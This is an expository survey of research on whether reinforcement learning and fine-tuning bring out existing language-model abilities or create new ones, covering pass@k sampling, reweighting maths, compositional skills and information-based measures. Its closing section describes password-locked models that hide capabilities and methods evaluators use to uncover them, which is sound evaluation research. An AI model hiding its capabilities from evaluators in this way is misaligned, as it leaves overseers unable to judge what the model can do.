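One remedy is to strengthen the skill before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues used part of their compute for mid-training, an extra stage of next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the rest for RL. In their main comparison, this split beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. With larger compute budgets, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems. Longer training can apparently make up for a weaker start if the model already succeeds occasionally.

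## How often must the base model show a behaviour before training can strengthen it?

RL reinforces answers that the model produces during training, so the minimum frequency for a behaviour depends on how many answers the model generates and whether practice on easier problems carries over to harder ones. Supervised fine-tuning has no such minimum, because its examples can contain answers that the model would never have produced.

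The usual test of whether a base model already has a behaviour is to sample the model many times and look for a success. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but its result depends heavily on the number of samples.

### Counting successes in repeated samples

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct is

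pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers, this gives:

| Samples | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks the behaviour. If 64 samples contain no success, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% (the upper 95% limit). When there are more samples and still no success, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of samples.

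Researchers usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers misses all the correct ones. With one correct answer out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

Published scores are averages over many questions, so they don't show how success is spread across those questions, which matters for training. A pass@64 of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, or that it solves each question about 1% of the time. RL can reinforce correct answers on every question in the second case, but in the first it can do so only on questions the model already solves every time.

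Lucky guesses can also count as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions their models solved. On grade-school word problems, 24 of the 25 questions that a base model rarely solved had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On AIME, five out of six did, leaving out one ambiguous case.

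The prompt matters too. A mechanism that is dormant in the tested format may produce no successes in any practical number of samples.

### What RL with a penalty does to a rare behaviour

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far RL can raise a rare behaviour. For a single prompt, let p0(y) be the probability of answer y before training, q(y) its probability afterwards, and R(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximise

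Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) ÷ p0(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, a condition that enters the calculation through a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β(ln[q(y) ÷ p0(y)] + 1) − λ = 0

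and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Z cancels when one answer is compared with another, so

odds after = odds before × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The odds then grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999, which become about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. Other starting rates and penalties give:

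| Rate before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When β is 0.1, a behaviour reaches 50% if it starts at about 1 in 22,000. Halving β moves that starting rate to about 1 in 500 million, so it is not a natural boundary between present and absent behaviours. The bottom row is a limiting case, because a language model's output function gives every possible text some probability, however small.

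The formula describes the best distribution under the objective, but training may never reach it. GRPO, for example, cannot reinforce a correct answer when all the answers it compares are wrong. In groups of eight, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers appears in about one group out of 1,250, so a run with 10,000 groups would contain about eight such groups. If the behaviour occurred in 1 in a million answers, the same run would have only an 8% chance of containing one.

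The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so success on one problem can raise or lower the success rate on others.

### Do RL-trained models solve anything the base model cannot?

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RL on problems whose answers a program can check. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not seen:

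| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, an RL-trained version of an instruction-tuned model solved 20, and the instruction-tuned model had already solved 19 of those.

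Yue and colleagues conclude that RL, as then practised, made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many samples were drawn.

The reweighting formula explains the rise in pass@1 but not the fall in pass@256. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the formula raises the chance of success on every problem where success isn't already certain, so pass@k should rise for every k. Yet pass@256 fell even on the problems used for training, from 67.2% to 64.3%. Some solutions must have become rarer as a side effect of reinforcing others. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

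Yue and colleagues had removed the penalty, so it cannot be what kept these models close to their starting point. When they added a small one, pass@128 was much lower. They suggest that the limit comes from sampling, since a model explores by generating text to which it already assigns high probability. Their RL runs were short by current standards, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results do not establish a limit for RL in general.

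### Reachable within what budget?

Li and Liu use the term accessible support for the behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget. Their line between elicitation and creation depends on it, and they distinguish four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** the base model already behaves this way fairly reliably, and the training examples cover it. SFT and RL then have similar effects.
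- **Tail reweighting:** the behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling. RL can make it common, which may look like a new ability.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** the behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. Training has to add search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or feedback from an environment.
- **Unsupported:** neither the training examples nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so training has nothing to strengthen.

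A calculation shows how a barrier differs from a tail. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, a full attempt succeeds once in 10 billion tries. With the same ability at each step, a search that can check each step before moving on needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

Li and Liu count only the first two regimes as elicitation. But because accessible support depends on a budget, the same training run can count as creation for a laboratory that samples 64 answers and elicitation for one that samples 100,000. Li and Liu acknowledge this, so they want researchers who make claims about capability to specify what produced a gain, such as reweighting or added search, instead of reporting only the gain. They also say that accessible support is a diagnostic concept with no unique way to measure it.

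Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a related idea a precise form. They compare a model with a source of good answers and ask how badly the model underrates them:

coverage profile at N = chance that a good answer is at least N times as likely under the source as under the model

Lower values are better. If the source gives an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, and the answer counts against the model for every N up to 1,000.

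They prove that this quantity determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N sampling falls short of the source. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Pretraining progress is usually measured by how well a model predicts text on average, which doesn't always reflect coverage. In an experiment on finding routes through graphs, the model's average match to the source kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. A base model with better average predictions may therefore be a worse starting point for RL.

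### Old skills in new combinations

The strongest evidence against a pure reweighting account comes from tasks in which a model knows each step but rarely combines them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that alter a string of letters, such as removing the vowels or repeating the string. The functions had meaningless names like "func_16", so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. They then used RL on problems that applied two functions in a row, and tested the model on combinations of functions held out from RL.

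Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to two-function problems never raised that accuracy above 2.6%.

The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the models before and after RL shrank as the number of samples grew. With five functions, it widened from 4 percentage points at one sample to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier results came partly from using tasks the base models could already solve with enough attempts, so RL provided little incentive to learn anything new.

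The model's errors also changed. Before RL, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination. After RL, none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

But the model already had a high pass@k on two-function problems before RL on combinations, so RL could reinforce complete successes there. The strengthened behaviour then carried over to longer problems, where successes had been rarer. The formula for a single prompt doesn't cover this transfer, but the transfer still depends on behaviour that the starting model sometimes showed.

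A widening gap in pass@k doesn't prove that training created a behaviour, either. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour in 1 of 100,000 samples. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.1, reweighting raises that rate to 18%. Pass@512 then rises from 0.5% to almost 100%, although training has only multiplied the odds of an existing behaviour. The pass@k curves of the base and trained models would meet only after several hundred thousand samples.

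The same caution applies to Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that RL can synthesise new skills. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on invented biographies, using questions that required either recalling memorised facts or reading new facts in the prompt. They then used RL to train it on questions that required both. One group of test questions used relations, such as "advisor", that had never appeared in a training question.

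RL nearly doubled the model's accuracy when it had already learned both skills separately, and the gap in pass@k between the model before and after RL remained at 512 samples. RL helped much less when the model had learned only one skill. Models trained directly on some of the combined questions started with similar accuracy but gained almost nothing from RL. In a separate comparison, the pass@k curves before and after RL for a model trained on combined questions had met by 32 samples.

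Cheng and colleagues show that two models with the same initial accuracy can respond very differently to RL. But the model with both skills already answered 24–35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on the type, so they do not show that RL can start without successes.

Models that learn skills separately often can't combine them without practice. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both, even when they had mastered each one. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL on programming tasks raised success on unseen combinations of skills from near zero to 60–70%, but success on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution stayed near zero.

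### Two measurements instead of one

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that such results conflict only if one ignores where each model started. Qu describes the starting point with two numbers:

- **Full-solution support:** how often the model produces a complete correct solution, measured by pass@k at the largest practical k.
- **Primitive coverage:** how reliably it performs each required step when told which step to perform. The least reliable step sets the score.

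If the base model can perform the required steps and often completes a solution, training can amplify existing solutions. If it can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution, the bottleneck is combining them. If it can perform few of the steps and rarely completes a solution, it may first need to learn a missing step. If it often completes a solution but seems unable to perform many of the steps, this suggests that the researchers have misidentified the steps or tested them badly.

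These categories resemble Li and Liu's, but Qu treats them as regions of a continuous space. The cutoffs are adjustable, and Qu recommends fixing them before training and then checking whether other values change the conclusions. A solution found once in five attempts and one found once in 100,000 can both count as amplification, though the second is far harder for RL to find.

Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives first 82145 and then 12145. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G.

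Three small models, two of them from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, first received supervised training on F alone or on both operations. Some versions then saw 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. All received the same RL, which rewarded an answer only if every intermediate step was right. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
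|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

The fourth row shows that having every component skill is not enough to solve problems that combine them. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when tested separately, but none solved any of the 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each. RL then did not improve the two Qwen models.

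Gemma improved anyway. Qu later found in the training logs that six of the 2,000 training problems had at least one success in 64 attempts before RL. That is at least six successes in 128,000 answers, or about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, if the test problems were equally hard, there was about a 64% chance of seeing no success in 9,600 test answers. So the test was too small to reliably detect a behaviour that was common enough for RL to strengthen.

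Qu looked at the logs only after seeing the result, and gives no such count for the Qwen models. The Qwen models' test results are consistent with any average success rate up to about 1 in 3,200, so the experiment does not show that they started with a lower rate than Gemma.

A hundred combined examples changed the outcome for both Qwen models, provided they had already learned F and G. In Gemma, much of the improvement came from the examples themselves, which raised pass@1 to 54.8% before RL began. The same 100 examples did not help models that had learned only F. Learning both operations therefore reduced the number of combined examples needed, but was not sufficient by itself.

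The third row shows that testing skills separately can miss a skill the model has. After 300 combined examples, models that had never practised G alone could sometimes use it within a complete solution, but they succeeded at most 1% of the time when asked to perform G by itself. An auditor using only that test would have concluded that they lacked the skill, yet RL raised their pass@1 to 17–40%.

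In this experiment, sampled successes predicted improvement better than separate skills did. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not establish whether measuring the skills improves a prediction based on full solutions. The models were also small, and the task had only two operations, whereas natural problems can often be broken into steps in several ways.

### Can RL learn to combine skills from scratch?

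More recent studies disagree about how much RL helps models combine skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with unfamiliar number symbols, then trained it with RL on chains of three to five subproblems. RL helped substantially if the supervised examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the subproblems separately.

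Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Different starting points could explain much of the tension. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-function problems, which their model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three subproblems. They do not report a large-sample success rate for the model without chain examples, which would test this explanation.

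*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports it with another set of string functions. On problems with four functions in a row, accuracy stayed below 3% with RL alone, even with twice the token budget. After a supervised warm-up on combinations of functions, accuracy was about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, find a smaller role for RL. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to write small programs that transform grids. A handful of supervised examples without shortcuts was enough to teach combination, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations, as measured by pass@64. Yuan and colleagues found that RL did extend it, so the disagreement is about whether RL can extend an initial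 ability as well as whether the model needs one.

When models already succeed often, RL on combined problems clearly helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

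### The same success rate can come from different mechanisms

Sampling measures how often a behaviour appears, while amplification concerns the strength of the mechanism behind it. A rough way to separate the two is

success rate = chance that the mechanism is triggered × chance that it succeeds once triggered

A rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from a mechanism that runs every time and almost always fails. It could also come from one that runs once in 5,000 attempts and then succeeds half the time. Pass@k is identical in both cases, and the reweighting formula predicts the same gain. But only the first would be a case of amplification, since the second mainly needs a more reliable trigger. (The formula also leaves out successes by luck or by some other route.)

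The arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues contain both kinds of change. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. A model could reason forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits the first kind of problem and backward reasoning the second.

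Before RL, a model taught only forward reasoning solved 97% of the first kind of problem, and one taught only backward reasoning solved 39% of the second. A model taught both chose between them roughly at random, and solved 64% of the first kind and 27% of the second. After RL on problems of the same length as the test problems, this model solved 97% of the first kind and 94% of the second.

On the first kind of problem, better selection can account for the whole gain, because the forward procedure already worked almost perfectly. On the second kind, perfect selection would have raised the score to only about 39%, so most of the gain must come from a better backward procedure. Selection was complete after about 40 training steps, while the procedures kept improving long afterwards.

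This separation was possible because the researchers had taught the model two recognisable procedures. For an ordinary base model, one could use what Qu calls a handoff curve, which shows how often the model completes a correct solution when given the first few steps. If one opening step raises success from 0.01% to 50%, the model can evidently do the later steps well once it has the right input. But the opening step may have been the only difficult part, in which case the model lacked part of the ability itself and not just a trigger for it.

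Researchers could test this more directly by collecting the rare successful answers and patching the relevant heads during those runs. Large effects would suggest a strong mechanism that seldom runs, while small effects would suggest a weak one that occasionally succeeds. Because a weak mechanism might have happened to do well in the selected runs, they would need to repeat the measurement on fresh samples from the same openings. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work the related question of how RL recruits and recombines the attention heads that recall memorised facts and read new ones.

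## How much information does it take to bring a weak capability out?

A capability that never appears in repeated sampling may still need very little training to bring out. Researchers have measured how much they must add to a model before it performs well, using the information absorbed from training data, the number of trained parameters, or the length of a program that adapts the model. If one example or a few bytes are enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. These measures don't identify which attention heads or MLPs produce the capability.

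### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information that a model absorbs from its training data. They start from the ordinary training loss:

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the correct answer)

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.1 nats, and at 14% the loss is about 2.0 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is also a code length, which is the length of the message one person would need to tell another the correct answer if both had the same model.

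Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining answer. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on all the examples, each measured before the model trained on that example.

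Part of this total is information that the model never learns to predict, since even the trained model has some loss on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = sum of the losses on n training examples when first met − n × final loss on new examples

Two hypothetical models train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 2.0 nats and end with 0.1. Comparing their losses before and after training would show the same improvement.

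- **The quick learner** has a loss of 2.0 on the first five examples and 0.1 on the rest. Its EDL is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 nats, or about 14 bits.
- **The slow learner** improves steadily, so its excess over the final loss falls from 1.9 to 0 and averages 0.95. Its EDL is 100 × 0.95 = 95 nats, or about 137 bits.

The model that learned quickly probably already had the capability, and training only had to specify the task. Donoway and colleagues call this elicitation, and they use "teaching" for cases where training has to supply a capability the model lacked.

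Adding data also affects the two learners differently. If training had stopped after 50 examples, the quick learner's EDL would still have been 9.5 nats. The slow learner's loss would only have fallen to 1.05, and its EDL would have been about 24 nats. Going from 50 to 100 examples therefore halves the quick learner's EDL per example, from 0.19 to 0.095 nats, and doubles the slow learner's, from about 0.48 to 0.95. Donoway and colleagues treat a falling EDL per example as the signature of elicitation and an initial rise as the signature of teaching.

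EDL also depends on the training algorithm. With a much lower learning rate, the quick learner might need 50 examples instead of five before its loss dropped. Its EDL would then be 95 nats, the same as the slow learner's, even though the starting model is unchanged. A batch size of 50 would have the same effect, because the loss on every example in a batch is measured before the update. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. But EDL values are comparable only when the training procedure is the same.

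### Why one example can be enough, and why it often isn't

Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to explain when EDL is small. One of them, hypothesis collapse, describes a learner that already knows several possible rules and has to find out which one applies. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of answer is wanted.

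If a learner considers eight rules equally likely and each predicts a different answer, the correct answer has a probability of 1/8 and supplies 3 bits of information. That one example identifies the rule, so the learner predicts every later answer correctly and saves up to 3 bits on each, or up to 3,000 bits over a thousand questions. With a million equally likely rules, the learner would need about 20 bits, or at least seven answers that each supply 3 bits.

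Coverage has the opposite effect. Suppose that a task consists of K unrelated facts, that each example reveals one of them at random, and that knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

For 100 facts worth one bit each, this gives:

| Training examples | Facts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
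| 20 | 18% | 1.8 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 179 | 83% | 53 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 500 | 99% | 96 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100 bits | 0.10 bits |

The first examples add little because most new questions are about facts the model hasn't seen. EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, because further examples mostly repeat known facts.

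A rule that applies to few inputs also contributes little. If it saves Δ bits on a share π of questions, it lowers the average loss by π × Δ, so saving five bits on 1% of questions lowers the average by only 0.05 bits. An auditor who measured EDL on a broad set of questions could therefore overlook a dangerous skill that few of those questions require.

The third complication is that a model may have to learn a format, such as "The answer is X", before it can show whether it knows X. It usually learns the format within a few examples, so EDL per example starts high and then falls. This can look like elicitation even if the model lacks the capability. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format separately.

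### Changing what the model knows beforehand

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough for it to reach a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a capability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

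Donoway and colleagues ran experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily in the elicitation cases but rose at first in the teaching cases.

Two controls support this interpretation. In the first, the researchers taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, before measuring EDL on the target task. The information needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. Prior knowledge was therefore a cause of the low EDL, at least in this case. In the second, they randomly shuffled the correct answers. EDL fell almost to zero, as it should if it measures generalisable information instead of memorisation or training effort.

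The experiments also suggest how much information a LoRA adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000–100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. Elicitation has the lower limit even though it needs less information in total. Donoway and colleagues regard the theoretical basis for these thresholds as an open question.

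### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit the information is to freeze almost the entire model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured

share of the gap recovered = (score with few parameters − score before training) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning. If those scores were 40% and 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 60%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny part of a model with billions. The pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes.

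The researchers chose the parameters at random, so those parameters were probably not where the model stored the capability. More likely, training them shifted the model's activations enough for existing mechanisms to perform the task.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix, it takes the two directions in which the matrix acts most strongly, and trains only a few numbers that control how to rescale and mix them. Many matrices share the same numbers. The researchers started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with either RL or SFT:

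| Trained parameters | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, so the RL update contains at most 208 bits. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT has to fit every word of the example solutions, including wording that doesn't matter. The RL reward provides at most one bit per sampled answer, but that bit directly indicates whether the answer succeeded. An evaluator who tried only SFT with 13 parameters would have greatly underestimated how easily the model could improve.

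The size of the gain depends on the test conditions, however. In a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Some of the 15-point gain in the table therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. But format is unlikely to explain all of it. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

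Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. TinyLoRA can only adjust directions that the weight matrices already use strongly, so its success would be expected under amplification. But Morris and colleagues did not trace any circuits, and the result would also fit a dormant mechanism.

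### The shortest program that does the task

Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of them into bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them. Critics have objected that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define

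task complexity given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model

The program can use the model's weights and standard Python libraries without adding to its length. It might contain a prompt, a few training examples and the code to train on them, or the finished weights of an adapter. The researchers use the model to compress any text, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the minimum length.

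Some of these limits are very low. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The script that runs an unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so adapting it took only about 1,400 more. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Getting the highest possible score from a pretrained model took far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the developers' own post-training, and recorded roughly how long a program had to be before the score levelled off:

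| Model and test | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 0.6 megabytes | about 1 kilobyte |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction following | 3 megabytes | about 1 kilobyte |
| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | about 1 kilobyte |

Olmo3-7B reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

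The gigabyte figure is probably a large overestimate. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program seems to store the whole fine-tuned model. The compressed training data takes only about 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should therefore be over a thousand times shorter.

Part of the drop in the figures after post-training may be due to the developers' including training data for both tests when they post-trained both models. A one-kilobyte program also doesn't mean that post-training added only a little information. Post-training stored what it added in the weights, which the program can use without their counting toward its size under the definition.

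### Two kinds of learning or one scale?

The strongest reason to think that elicitation and teaching are different in kind is that the amounts of information they need differ by orders of magnitude. EDL per example also moves in opposite directions for the two as the amount of data grows. Donoway and colleagues say the gap between the adapter limits suggests a fundamental distinction.

But their own coverage formula produces both trends from a single curve. EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per missing fact, then falls. With two missing facts, the peak comes after about four examples, so an experiment that starts with ten would show only the decline. With 10,000, the peak comes after about 18,000 examples, and an experiment that stops at 5,000 would show only the rise. The two signatures can therefore reflect how much is missing relative to the amount of data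 tested.

The growth equation for a mechanism made of two equal weights leads to a similar conclusion. With a target strength of 1, adding up the loss over the whole of training gives

EDL = ¼ × [ln(1/u0) − 1 + u0] × number of examples per unit of training time

where u0 is the starting strength. Leaving out the last factor, which depends on the learning rate, EDL is 0.05 for a starting strength of 0.5, 0.35 for 0.1, 0.90 for 0.01 and 2.05 for 0.0001. It rises gradually as the mechanism gets weaker, and there is no point at which amplification suddenly turns into something else. The formula breaks down only at a strength of exactly zero.

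EDL can also reveal a head start that patching would miss. By the same calculation, a mechanism whose two weights start at 1 and 0 has an EDL of only 0.21, which is lower than that of a mechanism with two equal weights and a starting strength of 0.1.

Li and Liu locate the boundary between elicitation and creation where the base model gives a demonstrated answer no probability at all. In their framework, the effort needed to make an answer as common as it is in the training examples depends on

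ln(probability in the examples ÷ probability under the base model)

The information needed would be infinite if the base model gave the answer zero probability, which never happens in a language model. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats, whether the answer starts at one in ten or one in a billion.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, provide evidence about the middle of the scale. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the official codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. They then recorded how many passes through the training data the model needed before it gave the right code:

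| Correct answers among the 50 samples | Average passes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 1.0 |
| Some, but under 10% | 3.4 |
| None | 11.4 |

The facts the model knew weakly fell between the two ends. The last group may also contain some weakly known facts, since 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. About 30% of that group was still unlearned when training ended after 20 passes, so the group's true average is higher than 11.4.

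These were arbitrary codes, which a model can learn one at a time. A skill with several steps might behave differently, because a single missing step can make all the others useless.

Overall, the evidence fits a single scale with two well-studied ends better than two separate kinds. The share of the gap recovered follows a smooth logistic curve in the number of trained parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff for how short a program must be to count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. Researchers could settle the question for skills by rerunning the pre-teaching experiment and varying the amount of pre-teaching in small steps. A gradual fall in EDL would favour a single scale, while a sudden drop would favour a real boundary.

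### What this means for testing models

An evaluator who fails to bring out a capability can't tell whether the model lacks it or the method was too weak. Researchers can test their methods on models in which they have hidden a capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which are fine-tuned to hide some of their capabilities unless the prompt contains a password.

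Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several methods on such models and on a new type whose hidden capability is harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden capability in both types, while activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the new type. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

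Failing to find a capability by prompting or steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it. But the hidden capabilities in these experiments were dormant, not weak, so the results don't show how well the same methods bring out a capability that is weak on every input.

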